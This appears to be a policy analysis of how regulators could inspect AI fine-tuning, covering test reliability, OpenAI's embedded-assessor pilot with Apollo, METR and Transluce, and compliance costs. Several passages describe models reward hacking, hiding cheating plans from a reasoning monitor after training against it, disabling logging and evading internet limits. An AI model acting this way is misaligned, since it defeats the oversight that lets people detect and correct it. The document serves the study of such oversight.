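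Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a regulator runs 20 tests on each of 12 weekly checkpoints and investigates any score outside a 95% forecast range, it can expect about 12 false alarms among the 240 results, even if every forecast is sound. Waiting until the same test gives an out-of-range score two weeks running would reduce this to about one false alarm in every two training runs, assuming the errors are independent, but would delay the response to real problems by a week.

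There is also no agreed pass mark for the most serious dangers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state defines catastrophic risk partly by its consequences, such as contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people or causing at least $1 billion in damage. There is no accepted way to convert a score of, say, 60% on a virology test into the probability of such an event. China's standards do contain pass marks, but a refusal rate mostly measures how a model responds to ordinary requests, rather than to those a determined attacker would make.

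The EU's main standard changes over time. A model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level isn't fixed. A score that puts a checkpoint among the leaders in January might be unremarkable by December, even though the model could do just as much harm. The Commission also expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first, and says the AI Office will work on a common approach if necessary.

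Even without a perfect pass mark, regulators could require every company to use the same tasks, time limits and tools, and to publish the uncertainty around each score. Results would then at least be comparable, which they often aren't now. But standardised tests give developers a fixed target to train towards.

### Measures that training can spoil

A measure loses its value once a developer trains a model to score well on it. Exams have the same weakness, since a student who memorises last year's answers can get full marks without understanding the subject.

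The problem is especially serious for proposals to monitor a model's written reasoning during training. A regulator could act on Apollo's claim about detecting subversive reasoning by requiring companies to keep the reasoning readable, monitor it throughout reinforcement learning and report what they find.

A hypothetical model cheats in 100 of 1,000 training attempts and mentions its plan in 80 of those 100. A monitor that read its reasoning perfectly would flag those 80 attempts. The developer then penalises every flagged attempt. A month later, the model cheats in 60 of 1,000 attempts but mentions its plan in only 5 of them. Flags have fallen by 94%, but cheating has fallen by only 40%. A regulator that set a limit of 10 flags per 1,000 attempts would fail the first model and pass the second, even though it could detect far less of the second model's cheating.

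Regulators could forbid developers to train against the monitor, but it is hard to define what counts as doing so. Under such a ban, developers could still repair a faulty task or scoring rule when the monitor found cheating, which removes the reward for cheating without teaching the model to hide its reasoning. But a developer might never penalise the reasoning directly and still discard the runs that triggered the most flags, which over time could favour models that reveal less. Apollo's proposed log of interventions would help outsiders see how often this had happened.

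Even untouched reasoning is incomplete evidence, because a model can act to satisfy its grader without mentioning it, as the o3 checkpoints sometimes did.

Regulators could also keep some tests and monitors secret. If a model fails 2% of the tests its developer knows about and 15% of similar secret ones, the developer has probably trained it to pass the known tests. Developers also must not use the secret test results to choose between checkpoints. If each unsafe checkpoint has a 10% chance of passing by luck and the results are independent, a company that submits ten of them has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) that at least one will pass. The regulator would need to limit the number of attempts and record every failure.

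### Which problems rules can solve

Lawmakers could fix most of the boundary and counting problems with better drafting. They could apply duties to the whole life of a model, count the training of specialist models that teach a final one, and add together successive modifications by different companies. They could also require developers to record every checkpoint they submit for testing. None of this requires a scientific advance, although companies would need clear instructions for estimating how much computing they use.

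Developers still need safeguards that survive further training. Evaluators need a way to tell a model that has become honest from one that has learned to look honest, and evidence that connects test scores to real harm. These will have to come from research. A law can fund that research and give researchers access to suitable models, but it can't make an unreliable test reliable by setting a pass mark.

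Until the science improves, a strange score at a checkpoint is a good reason to run more tests, question the company or tighten security. It is a weak reason to stop a training run without supporting evidence, such as logs of a model breaking out of its test environment. A reassuring score deserves even less weight, because chance, the wrong test format or training against the test can make a dangerous model look safe.

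## Should government staff or independent assessors do the inspecting?

A score from an unfinished model proves little by itself, so a lot depends on the inspector's judgment. An inspector has to choose which transcripts to sample, decide whether to believe an engineer's explanation, and judge when a pattern is serious enough to report. Some supporters of inspection want government staff to do this work, while others want private verifiers, which are firms that a regulator licenses to check developers. So far, AI companies have mostly used assessors they choose themselves.

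### What the job requires

Inspectors need the skill to understand a training run and independence from anyone who stands to gain from the result. They also need the legal power to see records a company would rather keep private and clearance to handle classified material, and they should be required to tell the public what they find.

| | Government staff | Licensed private verifiers | Assessors the company chooses |
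|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Varies with pay and recruitment | Potentially high, but the profession barely exists yet | High among the few established groups |
| Independence | Strong against the company, weaker against politicians | Weak if the company picks and pays the verifier | Weak unless the contract protects them |
| Legal power | Strong if a law grants it | Whatever the licensing law provides | None beyond the contract |
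| Security clearance | Easiest to arrange | Possible, but slow | Possible for a few people |
| Duty to publish | Only if a law requires it | Can be a condition of the licence | Whatever the contract allows |

Governments struggle to hire skilled inspectors because companies can pay far more. But governments have a clear advantage when an inspection involves classified information. The hacking test that President Trump ordered in June is classified, so an assessor without clearance can't run it or learn its threshold.

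Licensing is meant to combine private skill with public authority, but the result depends heavily on who picks the verifier. Suppose three licensed firms assess the same doubtful model, and each has an independent 30% chance of passing it. If the regulator assigns one firm at random, the model has a 30% chance of passing. If the company can quietly consult all three and hire one that would pass the model, the chance rises to about 66% (1 − 0.7^3), even if all three firms are honest.

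### The September pledges and the White House accord

The current experiment with outside assessors began with promises from AI companies. In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access". In an open letter six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum cited similar calls by Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Apollo Research understood the promised access to cover training, evaluation and deployment. It warned that the commitments might achieve little if evaluators had too few resources or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

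OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants outsiders to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of a given activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case. They would also check whether training methods reward deception, reward hacking or getting round restrictions, a check close to what supporters of inspection during fine-tuning have asked for.

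The same principles would give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish, and would let them request redactions. A delay makes sense for a security hole, because criminals could use the details before the company repairs it. It makes less sense for a finding that training rewarded deception, because publishing that gives attackers little help, and a long delay could let the company release the model before customers hear about the finding.

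The White House accord followed on 29 September, signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft did not sign, although Nadella had backed embedded evaluators earlier in the month. The accord contained four voluntary commitments, covering an internal safety team, an external auditor, technical controls and board review, but set no dates. An external auditor is also a much looser commitment than an evaluator with an employee's access, so a company could keep its promise to the White House and still fall well short of what its chief executive had said in public two weeks before.

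### The dismissals at OpenAI

Two days after the accord, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had asked to investigate. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but it did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the incident. The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers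 in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers gave a different account of the firings. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that the IT department hadn't removed it even though she asked them to when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and said they had not leaked concerns to a news outlet about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

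Nobody outside the company can settle this on the public evidence. OpenAI has not said what information it thinks the three researchers mishandled, and the researchers, who have given their own accounts, have an obvious interest in clearing their names. A company is entitled to dismiss staff who break reasonable confidentiality rules, and it may have legal reasons for not discussing individual cases.

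The effect on inspection doesn't depend much on who is right, because an engineer who believes that speaking frankly to an assessor could lead to dismissal will say less. The three wrote that current employees were already afraid to speak up, and feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI continued the work, signing a new agreement with METR the following month, but narrow access became the main complaint about that month's agreements.

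A written rule agreed before the assessors arrive would protect both sides. It could list what staff may discuss freely, what they must clear first, and whom to ask when they aren't sure. Government inspectors could offer employees stronger protection than contracted assessors can, because a law can give inspectors the right to interview staff and make it illegal to punish anyone for answering.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

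OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors were Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms, and the assessors have described others.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Published terms |
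|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewards subversion, whether tests or internal use reveal it, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records; METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
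| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models, to help monitor and debug training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Two of these assignments deal directly with fine-tuning. METR will look for misbehaviour across a whole reinforcement learning run, although OpenAI chose the run. Apollo's first report will cover training incentives, and OpenAI promised to give Apollo selected checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of when staff intervened in training. Apollo had asked for those records months earlier. The pilot is therefore meant to provide much of the evidence that an inspector of fine-tuning would need.

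Goodfire is harder to call independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also notes a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the company down. Goodfire's work could still make models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an audit.

### Limits on access and publication

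Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team in advance and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard, since a public refusal can harm a company's reputation.

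Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised these limits in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that the field has no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

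The rules on publication matter just as much. If an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had paused a training run after a model disabled its own logging, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it some other way. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose that and explain how it limits its conclusions, but readers wouldn't know what information was missing.

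OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to similar requests, but it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar model this winter, it could report them to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. It couldn't report them to the public or, under the published terms, to anyone in government.

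By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about the scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training," according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had earlier said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. OpenAI called Meinke's description a mischaracterisation, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported. Both outlets are minor, and OpenAI may have a fuller answer than they reported. If Meinke is right, Apollo could at best say whether one part of one run rewarded subversion, which would be weak evidence about OpenAI's models in general.

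The pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and an ordinary employee doesn't need a list of approved colleagues. OpenAI says the pilot does meet the White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. He also welcomes the pilot because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, so OpenAI could still close some of the gap. But the company could also narrow the access further, and assessors would have no legal way to object.

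### The December deadlines

The six signatories and the administration's AI task force set the accord's dates at a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. By the same date, the companies will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance.

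According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, one purpose of the controls is "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." This describes the Hugging Face attack well. That goal would also give an auditor a good reason to read training records, since agents had tried to get around internet limits during training runs in May.

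The companies decide whether any auditor will do so. The published commitments don't specify what the auditor may see, who has to approve the choice of firm, or whether anyone must publish the results. As Stan points out, the auditors also have no set date to finish. A company could sign a contract with an accountancy firm on 31 December, show it only the safety reports it has already published, and still meet the deadline for hiring an auditor. The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies hire their auditors a month before they need any internal standards for the auditors to check.

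These commitments still put real pressure on signatories, because the government can ask whether they have been kept. If a signatory has no auditor by January, officials and journalists will notice, and the company will have broken a dated promise to an administration that has shown it can delay a product. But this pressure depends on the administration's continued interest, and a company that gave its auditor very little to inspect would feel hardly any of it.

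### Private verifiers in proposed laws

Congress could require outside checks without employing the inspectors itself. Both versions of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act take this approach. The July text relied on a yearly audit of each large developer. Such an auditor mainly compares what a company does with what it promised in its safety framework, so if the framework didn't mention fine-tuning, the auditor might have no reason to ask about it.

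Under the December revision, independent organisations test models and the government can block dangerous ones. This is stronger than a yearly audit because a bad result could lead to a government order. Its weakness is the lack of binding federal safety standards. Without them, two competent verifiers might disagree about whether it is acceptable for a model to have cheated in 2% of its training attempts, and a company that knew their views could hire the more lenient one. Schiff's MONITOR Act also leaves testing to independent organisations, but ties the results to a licence.

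Anthropic's draft bill relies on private verifiers too, and in its June framework the company had already accepted that someone other than the developer should be able to stop a release. OpenAI's blueprint from the same month also gives certified outside assessors a role, but not the power to stop a release.

How well any of these designs works will depend on details such as who chooses the verifier and who pays it. A law can let the company choose its verifier from a list, or have the regulator assign one. It can let the company pay the verifier directly, or collect a fee from every developer and pay the verifiers from a common fund. If the regulator assigned verifiers and the fund paid them, they would lose most of their incentive to please the companies they inspect. But a regulator under political pressure could then assign a harsh verifier to a company it disliked. Random assignment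 among qualified firms would reduce that risk, once there were enough firms to choose from.

There are few independent assessors so far. Apollo, METR and Transluce already share the work at one company. If the law suddenly required every frontier developer to hire an assessor, some of the new entrants would have no experience with training runs, and a regulator would have to decide how low to set the licensing standard. An assessor that passed the licensing exam but had never looked at a reinforcement learning environment could give the public more confidence than its inspection justified.

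### Does government have the capacity?

The alternative is to have officials do the inspecting, as the SAFE AI Act would. The number needed can be roughly estimated from Apollo's team, which had six people for four months, or 24 person-months, on an assignment that Apollo considers too narrow. The same effort for three training runs a year at each of the six companies that signed the accord would take 432 person-months, or 36 full-time inspectors. A government would also need inspectors for biology, hacking and security, as well as managers and lawyers.

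Thirty-six inspectors would be a lot for CAISI, the US testing centre, though few for a government. If each cost $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, together they would cost $14.4 million a year. Congress allowed only up to $10 million in its 2024 spending law to set up the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The UK government had announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The US and UK sums are old and cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to what either body can spend today, but they show how differently the two governments started out.

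Some of those who want CAISI's testing to succeed, including the think tank IAPS, have criticised it. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, a critical April briefing from Transformer, reported that the centre was also about to get a new director.

In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI's staff answer informally to the White House, a problem that more money would not fix. An inspector in that position may be free of the company's influence but still hesitate to publish findings the administration won't like. Officials might also press the centre to find fault with a company that had annoyed the president. Informal control matters more for inspection than for tests at release, because inspectors would see a company's most valuable secrets and could embarrass it at any time.

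Congress could give the director a fixed term, require the centre to publish its findings on a set schedule, and make officials disclose any request from the White House to change or delay a report. These ordinary remedies would not make the centre immune to pressure, but they would leave a record of it.

AISI shows that a government body can acquire the necessary skill. Its December tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were technically demanding, and it published the result even though it was unflattering to OpenAI. However, AISI is a testing body, not a regulator. It works with models that companies, most of them American, agree to share, so a US ban on sharing with foreign governments could end its access however skilled its staff are.

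The European Commission is in almost the opposite position. Under its July regulation, officials can demand every level of access that a developer gives its own employees, which is what Altman promised and Transluce says it didn't get. The Commission has not yet shown that it has staff who could use that access well.

### Who meets the minimum conditions?

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter sets out five conditions that can be used to compare these arrangements. The Forum published the letter before the accord and OpenAI's agreements, so the conditions aren't a reaction to either. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known scientists, but also Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, whose organisations would get more work if companies followed the letter.

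| Condition in the letter | OpenAI's pilot | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control and no payment that depends on findings | Partly: Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, subject to redactions | Not in the published commitments |
| Several organisations with different expertise | Yes | No: one auditor is enough |
| Public methods and findings, narrow redactions, direct contact with the board | Partly: assessors can publish the limits on their work, but not results on internal models | Not in the published commitments |
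| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Not in Transluce's published terms | Not in the published commitments |
| The same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | No | Not in the published commitments |

OpenAI's pilot goes further than the accord requires, but fully meets only the condition about using several organisations. Its redaction rules are much looser than the letter's. The letter would allow a company to remove material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could include nearly everything an embedded assessor learns.

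METR's earlier work had some of the same limits. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. Companies do give it access and free use of their models. In its spring pilot, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, which then approved the non-public facts it could disclose. This arrangement meets the condition on payment but not the one on editorial control. Refusing payment also leaves METR dependent on donors and on companies that can decline to invite it back.

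Contracts can meet the first three conditions if a company is willing, but protecting assessors from retaliation by contract is harder. A company can promise not to sue, but it is unlikely to promise to keep inviting assessors who embarrass it, and not inviting them back is a simple way to retaliate. Equal access is also hard to secure by contract, because the company can reinterpret the agreement once the work has begun, as Apollo believes OpenAI did.

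A law could deal with both problems by having the regulator, rather than the company, choose the assessors. The regulator would appoint them for a fixed term, pay them from a levy on developers and guarantee them access to training records and staff. The assessors would publish under their own names, and officials with clearance would handle the classified tests. The regulator would need only a small technical staff, enough to recognise poor work and act on a serious finding. None of the three bills before Congress has been described as going this far, though the December FRONTIER Act has the two main parts, independent testers and a regulator that can block a model.

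## What oversight of fine-tuning would cost developers and competition

A law that guaranteed access to training records would open a developer's most closely guarded work to people it hadn't chosen. Developers also worry that reviews would delay their products, that small firms couldn't afford to comply and that Chinese companies would catch up. Many people on both sides of these arguments have money at stake.

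### Why fine-tuning records are valuable

A rival that already has a good base model could use stolen task environments almost immediately. SemiAnalysis analysts put the price of one high-quality software task at five figures, so 10,000 tasks would cost at least $100 million.

Scoring rules are valuable because they reflect what developers learned from earlier failures. A developer might spend months discovering that its grader gives high marks to confident but wrong medical answers, then write a check that catches those answers. A rival who read the check could copy it in an afternoon.

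An inspector could take away some secrets without copying a file, for example by remembering that a company has its model attempt each task sixteen times and drops any task the model solves more than 80% of the time. A rival that knew which settings worked could skip many trial and failed runs, which took up most of the computing in Olmo 3's post-training.

An inspector might leak secrets deliberately, by selling them or taking them to a new employer, or accidentally, by publishing a report with an example that reveals too much. A hacker could also break into the inspector's laptop. An inspector who used a rival company's AI model to analyse transcripts might send the secrets to that rival's servers. METR left much of its analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts to AI agents, so inspectors and companies should agree in advance which models may read the records and where those models run.

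### Inspecting without taking copies

A regulator can reduce the risk of theft by leaving records with the developers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal that would instead have made developers provide code, training data and model weights on request. If five companies sent such material to one agency, a foreign spy could get all of it by breaking into one system. Charnock and colleagues argue that assessors working inside a company can get deeper access under stronger security controls.

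The most sensitive records could stay in a secure room with no internet connection, where inspectors leave their phones outside and a company employee checks any notes they take out. For some questions, inspectors wouldn't need to read the tasks. They could write a program that tries to cheat in 2,000 randomly chosen environments and reports only how many gave a high score, say 36 (1.8%). The company would check that the program didn't copy anything, and the inspectors would check that the company had run it on the right environments. They could then ask to read a few of the 36.

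These precautions slow the work down, and a company could abuse them by refusing to let a note that embarrasses it leave the room. A neutral official who could settle disputes over notes within a day or two would make such abuse harder.

Confidentiality law also helps protect developers' trade secrets. In the United States, it is a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learned at work unless they are authorised to, and agencies can withhold trade secrets from freedom of information requests. Private assessors are mostly bound by contracts and ordinary trade secret law, though a licensing law could give them stricter duties. Any such law would need an exception for safety findings, because otherwise an assessor who found that training rewarded deception might have to keep it secret.

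Banning inspectors from working for rivals of the companies they inspected would deal with the secrets they remember. A year might be long enough, since fine-tuning methods change quickly. But the ban would make it even harder to recruit people who could earn far more at an AI company, so the regulator might have to pay them during that year. A contract may not be enough to impose the ban, because California, where several leading developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Congress could write the ban into law instead.

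The government could also help developers protect themselves. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study that drew on security rules in other industries, suggests giving AI companies more access to government programmes for vetting staff and for penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a company's systems to find weaknesses. With this help, a company might be more secure with inspectors than it had been without them.

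Developers benefit from calling as much as possible a trade secret, because secrecy also hides their mistakes. Evaluation groups need access to do their work, so they have a reason to play down the danger of leaks. Developers can easily defend a refusal to let inspectors copy 10,000 tasks by citing security, but that defense is much weaker if they won't let a vetted inspector read 50 of them in a sealed room.

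### How long a review would delay a release

How much a review burdens a developer depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose a developer releases a model every 56 days and spends all of that time fine-tuning it. The government then introduces a 30-day review.

| When the review happens | Days between releases | Releases a year | Effect on release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 56 | 6.5 | None |
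| After fine-tuning, while the developer works on its next model | 56 | 6.5 | Every model arrives 30 days late |
| After fine-tuning, while the next model waits | 86 | 4.2 | The developer falls another 30 days behind with each release |
| During the last 30 days of fine-tuning | 56 | 6.5 | No delay unless late changes need more tests |

In the second case, the developer stays a month behind where it would have been, but the delay doesn't grow. The third case is much worse. It is unlikely at a large company with several teams, but a small company might need the same engineers both to answer the reviewers' questions and to build the next model.

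A review alongside fine-tuning would start on day 26. If the developer changed the model in the final week and officials needed five more days to repeat some tests, the release would be five days late. Scores from an unfinished model can mislead, so officials would still need to check the final version. It would probably be best to do most of the testing during fine-tuning and keep a few days at the end for the tests whose results are most likely to change.

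The government would also need enough staff to avoid a queue. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs and thinks that, at this scale, a government-run assessment could be faster than a new system of private assessors. If all five labs released models every 56 days, they would need 150 days of reviews per cycle. Two review teams could provide only 112 days, so the backlog would grow by 38 days each cycle. Three teams could provide 168 days, which would be enough to keep up.

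An order to pause training would cost more per day than a review that ran alongside it. If a developer were using 20,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each, a pause would leave $960,000 worth of computing idle a day, or $9.6 million over ten days. The developer could recover some of this by giving the chips other work. Inspectors who only read logs or test saved checkpoints needn't stop the training.

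The delays on record from 2026 came mostly from waiting for the government's review framework, not from the tests. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its latest class of tools that summer while the administration finished the framework. The June order gave officials 60 days to do so, so a company that waited the whole time would have lost about two months, twice the maximum length of a review.

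The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* cites Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an example of the uncertainty that governments and developers face without a clear law.

Both episodes are better evidence of the costs of improvised rules than of the costs of a regular review. Clear rules could avoid some of those costs. But even in August, people familiar with the framework told Ramkumar that companies and the White House might disagree about which models counted as state of the art. Industry executives also thought skipping the voluntary review would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem.

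Any delay would also affect competition between American companies. Ramkumar reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the administration, while SpaceX and Meta might not. SpaceX and Meta could therefore gain customers while their rivals wait, which gives those rivals a financial reason to want reviews that are shorter or cover more companies.

### Whether fixed costs favour large firms

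A company with one million customers needs lawyers, security staff and people to answer inspectors, and so does a company with one hundred million. These costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue.

FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft of the act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. That is about seven times the $14.4 million estimated earlier for 36 inspectors of fine-tuning, though CAISI would have many other jobs. If Congress recovered the full amount from five developers in equal shares, each would pay $20 million a year, which is 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue but 0.04% for one with $50 billion. A levy proportional to revenue would remove that difference, though each company would still have to pay for its own compliance staff.

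In RAND's study, Mitch and colleagues examined seven US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and warned that overly strict rules could create barriers for small firms. They also compared four approaches to AI security and rated government-enforced standards highest for security and compliance, but worst for the burden on industry. They gave voluntary cooperation the opposite ratings. The study covers protection against theft and misuse, and the researchers rated the burden only as low, medium or high, so their results don't show how much inspecting fine-tuning would cost.

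One remedy in the RAND study is to match a company's duties to its risks and capacity. Existing and draft laws use thresholds for this purpose. The draft Great American AI Act would apply its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Smaller frontier developers would have to publish a transparency report with each release and report serious incidents within 15 days, but would not face the twice-yearly audits required of large ones.

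A revenue threshold can also exempt a rich company that has nothing to sell yet. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an online commentary, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, led by Ilya Sutskever. The spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed would handle such companies better, because a company with no revenue can still spend billions on research.

The FRONTIER Act combines several tests to decide which developers it covers. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the July version had three categories of coverage, and that any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to file transparency and incident reports. Several thresholds are better than one because a growing company takes on its duties gradually instead of all at once in the year it passes $500 million.

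Rules passed or drafted by June 2026 would probably have added little to large developers' costs. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that many duties in the Great American AI Act draft closely followed state laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state measures that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. These rules are a poor guide to the cost of inspecting fine-tuning, because few companies currently let outsiders read training records.

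Penalties can also hurt small companies more than large ones. The Great American AI Act draft would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, while the three state laws cap the total at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A 30-day violation could therefore cost $30 million under the federal draft. That would be 6% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.06% for one that takes in $50 billion.

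For companies building a frontier model, compliance is probably a minor obstacle compared with the price of computing. Compliance would matter much more to downstream developers who adapt existing models. The research model in *DEEPRUBRIC* cost about $1,700 to train, so a $10,000 safety review would have cost nearly six times as much as the training. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation can burden smaller actors disproportionately. They also point out that if all the duties fell on the original developers, those companies might respond by restricting harmless modifications too.

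Large developers can gain from expensive rules that keep out smaller competitors, or from weak federal rules that prevent stronger ones. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) accused Anthropic of trying to prevent stronger rules in this way. The company had circulated a draft bill that Hashim considered weaker than the FRONTIER Act and saw as a sign that its business interests had prevailed over its safety concerns. Small developers and their investors benefit from high thresholds, which keep their costs down. A company's motive doesn't make its argument wrong, but lawmakers should ask for actual compliance budgets before accepting any claim about costs.

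### Would restraint help Chinese developers?

The argument from foreign competition is that if American developers have to wait for inspectors and Chinese developers don't, the Chinese companies will catch up. Customers may then switch to models that no American official has examined, and the United States will have less influence over how the technology develops.

Chinese labs are already the global default for open-weight models, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). The White House review covers closed American models but not the Chinese models that people can download.

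How much ground American companies would lose depends on whether reviews delay work on the next model. If an American developer were six months ahead of its closest Chinese rival, a 30-day review that overlapped with that work would reduce its lead to five months, and later reviews would not reduce it further. A review during fine-tuning might not reduce the lead at all. But if each review held up the next model, the developer would lose another month with every release. At one release every 86 days, its lead would disappear after six releases, or about 17 months. The risk of losing ground is therefore a strong argument against badly timed reviews, but only a weak one against inspection in general.

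Chinese companies also have to pass their own government's tests, which means American companies aren't competing against firms that can release whatever they like. But those tests deal largely with political content, so they don't show that China would accept similar limits on dangerous abilities.

Inspections might even protect an American lead. A Chinese developer that stole a model's weights or training methods would gain far more than it could from a 30-day delay. RAND's study rates government-enforced standards the best of its four options for defending against theft by hostile states. Inspectors create a new route for leaks, but in a good inspection they could also find that hundreds of employees have access to files that only ten need.

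The US government has other ways to preserve a lead, such as controlling exports of advanced chips. Hashim and colleagues report that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive in the first week of December about chips allegedly diverted to China. If many advanced chips reach Chinese developers, that could affect the race more than a month of testing would.

American developers gain financially whenever this argument leads to lighter rules. Closed developers can also gain from restrictions on cheap Chinese models that compete with their own. Nvidia has different interests because it sells the chips that run AI models and releases open-weight models itself. In July it organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models, which the administration had considered as a response to Chinese competition. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight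 Models* that OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence attracted attention. Anthropic, which had released no open-weight models, did not sign.

### Effects on open-weight release

Open-weight developers can't recall a model once they publish it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

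Published descriptions of the SAFE AI Act draft do not fully support the charge that it would end open release altogether by requiring developers to get government approval and making them liable for versions that strangers fine-tuned later. The sponsors released the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

The SAFE AI Act draft would let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models, while the MONITOR Act would require approval for every release of an advanced model. The practical difference could be small for open weights. Under either bill, an official may block an open release but allow a closed release of the same model, because nobody can recall open weights once they are released and users can remove the model's refusals.

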